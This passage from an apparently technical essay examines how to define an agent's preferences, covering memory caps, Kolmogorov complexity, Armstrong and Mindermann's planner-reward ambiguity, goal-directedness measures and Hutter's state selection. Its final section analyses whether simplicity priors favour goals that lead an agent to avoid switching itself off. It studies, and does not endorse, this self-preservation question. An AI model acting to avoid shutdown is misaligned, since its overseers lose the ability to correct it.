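Even if everyone agrees on the events, no particular cap on the number of memory states is obviously correct, because a cap can exclude an ordinary goal and allow a pointless one. A child could follow the goal of visiting the left room more often than the right by keeping count, but if the visits can go on without limit, an agent with this goal needs more memory states than any finite cap allows. A robot that alternates forever between twitching left and twitching right needs only two.

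It is also unclear whether a cap should count memory states or the length of a window of recent interaction. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) limits an agent to a window, and notes that many practical policies depend only on such a window. But an agent that may have to name the first toss of a coin at any later time needs only a few memory states, and no fixed window is long enough for it. A window can also require many states. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) represents a policy based on the last k observations with (|Z| + 1)ᵏ states, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. For two colors and a window of ten steps, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. A cap on states could therefore allow the coin agent and rule out an agent with a ten-step window, while a cap on window length could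 do the reverse.

Rubinstein calls his measure "very naive" and suggests that other measures might consider the complexity of the rules for moving between states. Under his measure, two 20-state machines are equally complex even if one moves through its states in order and the other needs a long table of exceptions. A limit on description length would distinguish between them.

A particular task does not determine how much memory to allow, either. Lusena and colleagues used several search methods to find good policies for small test problems, such as mazes. The methods were more likely to find an optimal policy when the researchers allowed more memory than that policy needed.

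### Limits set by the agent's hardware

Basing the cap on the agent's physical memory would be less arbitrary. A device that stores k bits has 2ᵏ memory states, and an engineer can find k without deciding which preferences are reasonable.

But for most machines, this cap is far too high to be useful. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, enough to record the color of the light at 8,192 steps. At one step a second, the device would have a complete history for more than two hours. A gigabyte would last for over 250 years. A tighter cap would have to count only the memory that the agent uses for its preferences, and we can't tell how much that is from the size of the hardware.

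People seem to have much tighter limits. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, gave people simple bandit tasks, in which they chose repeatedly between options and learned from the results. The best procedure required tracking a moderate number of states. Most people used simpler procedures, which often earned less. When a computer tracked and organized past events for them, they switched to the most complex procedures, which were also the best. This is good evidence that memory states are a burden for people, and that a cap based on what someone can do unaided may fail once she has a computer or a notebook.

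A preference can also depend on facts that the agent has never stored. Suppose a woman wants to do whatever her grandmother's will says about the family house, and the will is in a lawyer's safe. Whether she prefers to sell or keep the house, once she knows the facts, depends on what her grandmother wrote years ago. She doesn't have to remember the will, because she can ask the lawyer. If we count the safe as part of her memory, the cap has to cover everything she can look up. If we count it as part of the world, the will is already part of the present state, and a cap on added memory doesn't restrict her preference.

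## Preferring simple utility functions and simple states

A cap on memory forbids utility functions that need more memory than the cap and treats the rest alike. A modeler could instead allow every utility function but give less weight to those with long descriptions. For example, if each extra bit of description halves a utility function's prior probability, one that needs 10 more bits than another is about 1,000 times less probable a priori. This approach allows the goal of visiting the left room more often than the right, which no memory cap could allow because it requires unlimited memory. The goal's description is short however long the visits go on.

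### The shortest program

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K_L(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program in the language L that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

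|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

This holds because an interpreter for M, written in L, followed by the shortest program for x in M, is a program for x in L. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so the complexity of x in L exceeds its complexity in M by at most that length. The same argument works with L and M swapped.

A constant c of 1,000 bits hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But most of the preferences in the two-door building take only a few words to describe, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them are simpler. Suppose the basic words of one language are "room" and "door". In this language, "end in room A" takes a single test, while the two-door agent's preference takes a longer formula, "room A and front door, or room B and side door". Another language has the basic words "door" and "match", where a match means room A after the front door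 or room B after the side door. In this language the two-door preference is just "match", and "end in room A" becomes "front door and match, or side door and no match". Each language's words can be defined in the other in a few bits, but which preference is simpler depends on the language.

Even "room A" has a long definition in a language whose basic words are the positions of particles, which is part of why Byrnes's microscopic version of honesty was so complicated. Low-level terms can also make a function short. In an online discussion, a critic of simplicity priors suggested that a fairly short function of a language model's weights and activations might describe everything the model computes as the minimization of some quantity. Because it would be written in those terms, the function would reveal little about what the characters the model plays want.

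### What a preference for simplicity rules out

If the agent with the red and green light acts for 20 steps instead of five, it can face 2,097,150 different situations. A policy picks one of two buttons in each, so listing its choices in full takes one bit per situation. Fewer than one policy in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the full list, because there aren't enough short programs. *Goals and short descriptions*, an essay on goal-directed behavior, makes the same point about lookup tables in general.

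Shah's recipe gives a utility function that awards a point for each press a policy prescribes. That function must be almost as long as the policy itself, because a short program can recover the policy from it by checking which button earns the point. By contrast, "a point for pressing left on red and right on green" takes one line of code. The claim that the agent maximizes some utility function of at most 1,000 bits has empirical content, because fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs are that short, and each can make at most one of the 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵⁰ policies uniquely optimal.

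However, the penalty applies to complicated preferences, whether or not they are about the past. With "room" and "door" as basic words, the two-door preference is only slightly longer than "end in room A". The robot that constantly twitches can have the very short goal of twitching. A goal that rewards copying a policy is also short when the policy is simple. If a short goal leads an agent to room A, then "a point for each step that someone with this goal would take" is only slightly longer than that goal. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants to be in room A or wants to take the steps that lead there.

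In another online discussion, a defender of utility theory proposed that simple utility functions will tend to be able to explain the behavior of highly capable agents. He granted that the usual coherence arguments don't support this claim. His opponent answered that many people live by moral rules about actions, even though such rules lead to very complicated utility functions.

### Separating goals from planning

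People often fail to do what is best by their own standards, so an observer who wants to know someone's goals must also work out how that person plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible, because some planner turns it into π. For example, a man who eats cake every day may love cake, or he may hate it and be very bad at avoiding it.

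The simplest compatible pair may not be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, and construct three other pairs that fit it.

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | Follows π whatever the rewards are |
| To take the actions in π, which earn 1 each | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
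| To avoid the actions in π, which cost 1 each | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The second row is Shah's recipe again. It also covers behavior that depends on the past because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, a modeler can include the whole history in the state.

To compare these pairs with the true one, let (p, R) be any pair compatible with π. A program for (p, R), plus a short instruction to apply p to R, produces π. Another short instruction turns π into any of the pairs in the table. If the two instructions take at most c bits together, then

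K(pair in the table) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so all three pairs in the table are within c bits of the minimum.

A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p does. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Describing the pair (−p, −R) takes only two more minus signs than describing (p, R), but it attributes the opposite desires to the person.

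Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is longer than the ones in the table. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to specify how much of each price came from the bias and how much from a liking for chocolate, but the policy contains only the prices. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. These arguments are plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann present their conclusion as a conjecture. They prove only that the true pair can't be much simpler than the pairs in the table, which is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify it.

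One reply is that the result depends on the language, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept. Someone could choose a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol "0", but they would already have to know the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language with short instructions, and say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

The choice of pair doesn't matter for prediction, since every compatible pair gives the same policy, but it does matter to anyone who wants to help. An assistant that accepted the third row would try to stop a person from doing everything he now does.

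The observer could also assume that people plan perfectly. This excludes the third row but not the second, because someone who is rewarded for following π gets the highest possible reward by following it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", such as beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as nearly rational. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

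### Scoring how much a goal explains

Several researchers have asked a different question, which is how well any goal explains a system's behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing a goal with the hypothesis that it is a device responding to its inputs by fixed rules. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

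P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four colored balloons. The triangle could be a device, which bases each move on its last move and whatever is in front of it, or an agent, which tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable if it was an agent as if it was a device. When it ran in circles, its moves were hundreds of millions of times as probable if it was a device.

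These results depend on which goals the researchers allowed. The four utility functions in the experiments reward only positions on the grid, not running in circles. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The triangle counted as an agent if the researchers allowed its goal to change along the way, and as a device otherwise.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version covering all computable goals and devices, weighted by description length. The invariance theorem creates a problem for this version. One of the device programs is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a constant number of extra bits. Penalizing devices for computing time weakens this result. But if agents' planning carries no such penalty, everything may then look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest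 compensating by counting every bit of the goal twice.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, started from a similar difficulty. The phrase "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is itself a description of the policy, so a policy's shortest description is never much longer than those of the goal and beliefs together. Kosoy therefore added the costs of computing time and memory, though she later found a version that works without them. In her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

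C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

C is the total cost, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favors simple environments. Suppose that matching a chess program's play takes at least 5,000 units, while specifying the goal of winning takes 200 and the beliefs take 300. The program then scores at least 4,500. If the goal is to copy the program's moves, specifying it takes about 5,000 units, which leaves nothing for g.

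Kosoy's definition allows any utility function that a finite machine can compute from the agent's observations and actions. The machine may have its own memory, like a reward machine, but the definition penalizes a larger preference memory, whereas the previous approach capped it. The twitching robot scores about zero, because twitching is as easy to do as it is to describe. But the two-door agent also scores about zero, for the same reason, so a low score doesn't mean that a preference is history-based.

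Kosoy hoped that her definition would answer Armstrong. She conjectured that if an agent scored high enough under two different goals, pursuing one would achieve the other almost as well as pursuing it directly. She later said that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a goal by how much better it predicts behavior than random guessing does. The method finds the most random policy that achieves each average level of success at the goal, then uses whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does. In the paper's example, a mouse goes left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69,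 although a simple change to the formula would make its score negative.

If the goal is unknown, the researcher chooses some target variables, and the measure uses the utility function over them that best predicts the agent's choices. Suppose a coin toss decides which door the two-door agent uses. If the only target variable is the final room, the agent scores 0, because no utility function over rooms predicts its choices better than chance. If the target variables are the room and the door, it gets the highest possible score, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately allow adding variables in this way. An agent that follows instructions, for example, may look aimless unless the instruction is a target variable. But if the agent's own actions are target variables, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, and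 mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

The measure can also give a higher score to a goal other than the one that produced the behavior. In one experiment, an agent had to reach any of several squares in a grid. As MacDermott and colleagues added more goal squares, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies earned a high reward. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and seemed to be pursuing only those.

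More recent work has not removed the dependence on a chosen set of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. Adding a fact to a goal raises the same problem as adding a fact to a state. Rajcic and Søgaard also raise this objection to a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera, which looks for signs of goals in a neural network's internal activity. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems that humans can override, relies on such measures but notes that they show only that some objective fits the behavior, not that the objective is the agent's own.

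### Choosing the state by its code length

All these measures start from a chosen description of the world. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, uses description length to choose the states themselves. An agent has a record of its observations, actions and rewards, and a map Φ assigns a state to each history. The best map is the one with the lowest total cost:

Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

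CL stands for code length, the number of bits needed to record something. The rewards take many bits to record if there are too few states to predict them well, and the sequence of states takes many bits if there are too many states.

In Hutter's example, each observation is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the present one. He considers maps that remember the last k observations and treats the maps themselves as free. His formulas, which ignore small constants, give these costs for 1,000 steps:

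| Observations remembered | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Remembering two observations scores best, which is correct because the reward depends on exactly two. Remembering a third adds states without making the rewards any easier to predict.

The method selects a state without being given one, but the result depends on several earlier choices, most importantly the reward. Hutter leaves rewards untouched because they are what the agent is trying to maximize, so the best map keeps the past facts that improve reward prediction enough to justify a more complex state. If the reward depended on the first toss of a coin, a good map would keep the result of that toss. A state chosen this way, like an information state, therefore can't show that a preference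 is history-based.

The result also depends on how much data there is and how the modeler weights the terms. After only 20 steps, the same formulas slightly favor remembering nothing, at about 46 bits against 48 for remembering two observations. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, point out that the number of bits needed to encode the states has nothing to do with reward, and that giving it equal weight can lead to poor choices, so they drop that term. Without it, remembering two observations in Hutter's example would be clearly better even after 20 steps, at about 14 bits against 46. Their agent builds its states from many yes-or-no questions about the history, which someone has to supply.

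Other papers make different trade-offs. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) studies ways of grouping histories into states that need not be Markov. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) weighs the detail of a state description against the complexity of the policies that use it, for an agent whose goals may change. Hutter calls the states "arbitrary" in the sense that they depend on the model. He also proposed an improved criterion that counts only the rewards and the model, but left open whether it was the right one.

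### The action log in two languages

A simplicity prior might also settle the disagreement between Ofer and Turner about a log that affects nothing else. In the two-button example, where pressing X first switches the agent off, if a language has separate words for the agent's location and its log, "be off" takes one test to describe and "be off, having pressed XY" takes two. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore gives more weight to goals that ignore the log than independent random values would. The three simplest goals about location are being off, being in the left room and being in the right room, and the last two favor staying on. Some goals about the log are also short, as Turner said, but they no longer outnumber the rest so heavily.

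Now suppose the basic words are "last press" and "match", where a match means that the agent pressed the same button twice. Together, these two words identify all four final states. But "be off" is now the compound "last press X and match, or last press Y and no match". The simplest goals are a last press of X, a last press of Y, a match and no match. The agent can achieve any of them whether or not it switches itself off first, so none of them favors staying on.

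The invariance theorem gives no reason to prefer either language. Translating between them takes only a few bits, but a difference of 10 bits would be enough to change the odds between two goals by a factor of about 1,000. Most people would find the first language more natural, and they could defend it on the grounds that an agent's location affects what it can do next, while the log doesn't. That is a reason to prefer states that help with prediction, and we have to use it to choose a language before we can measure length.
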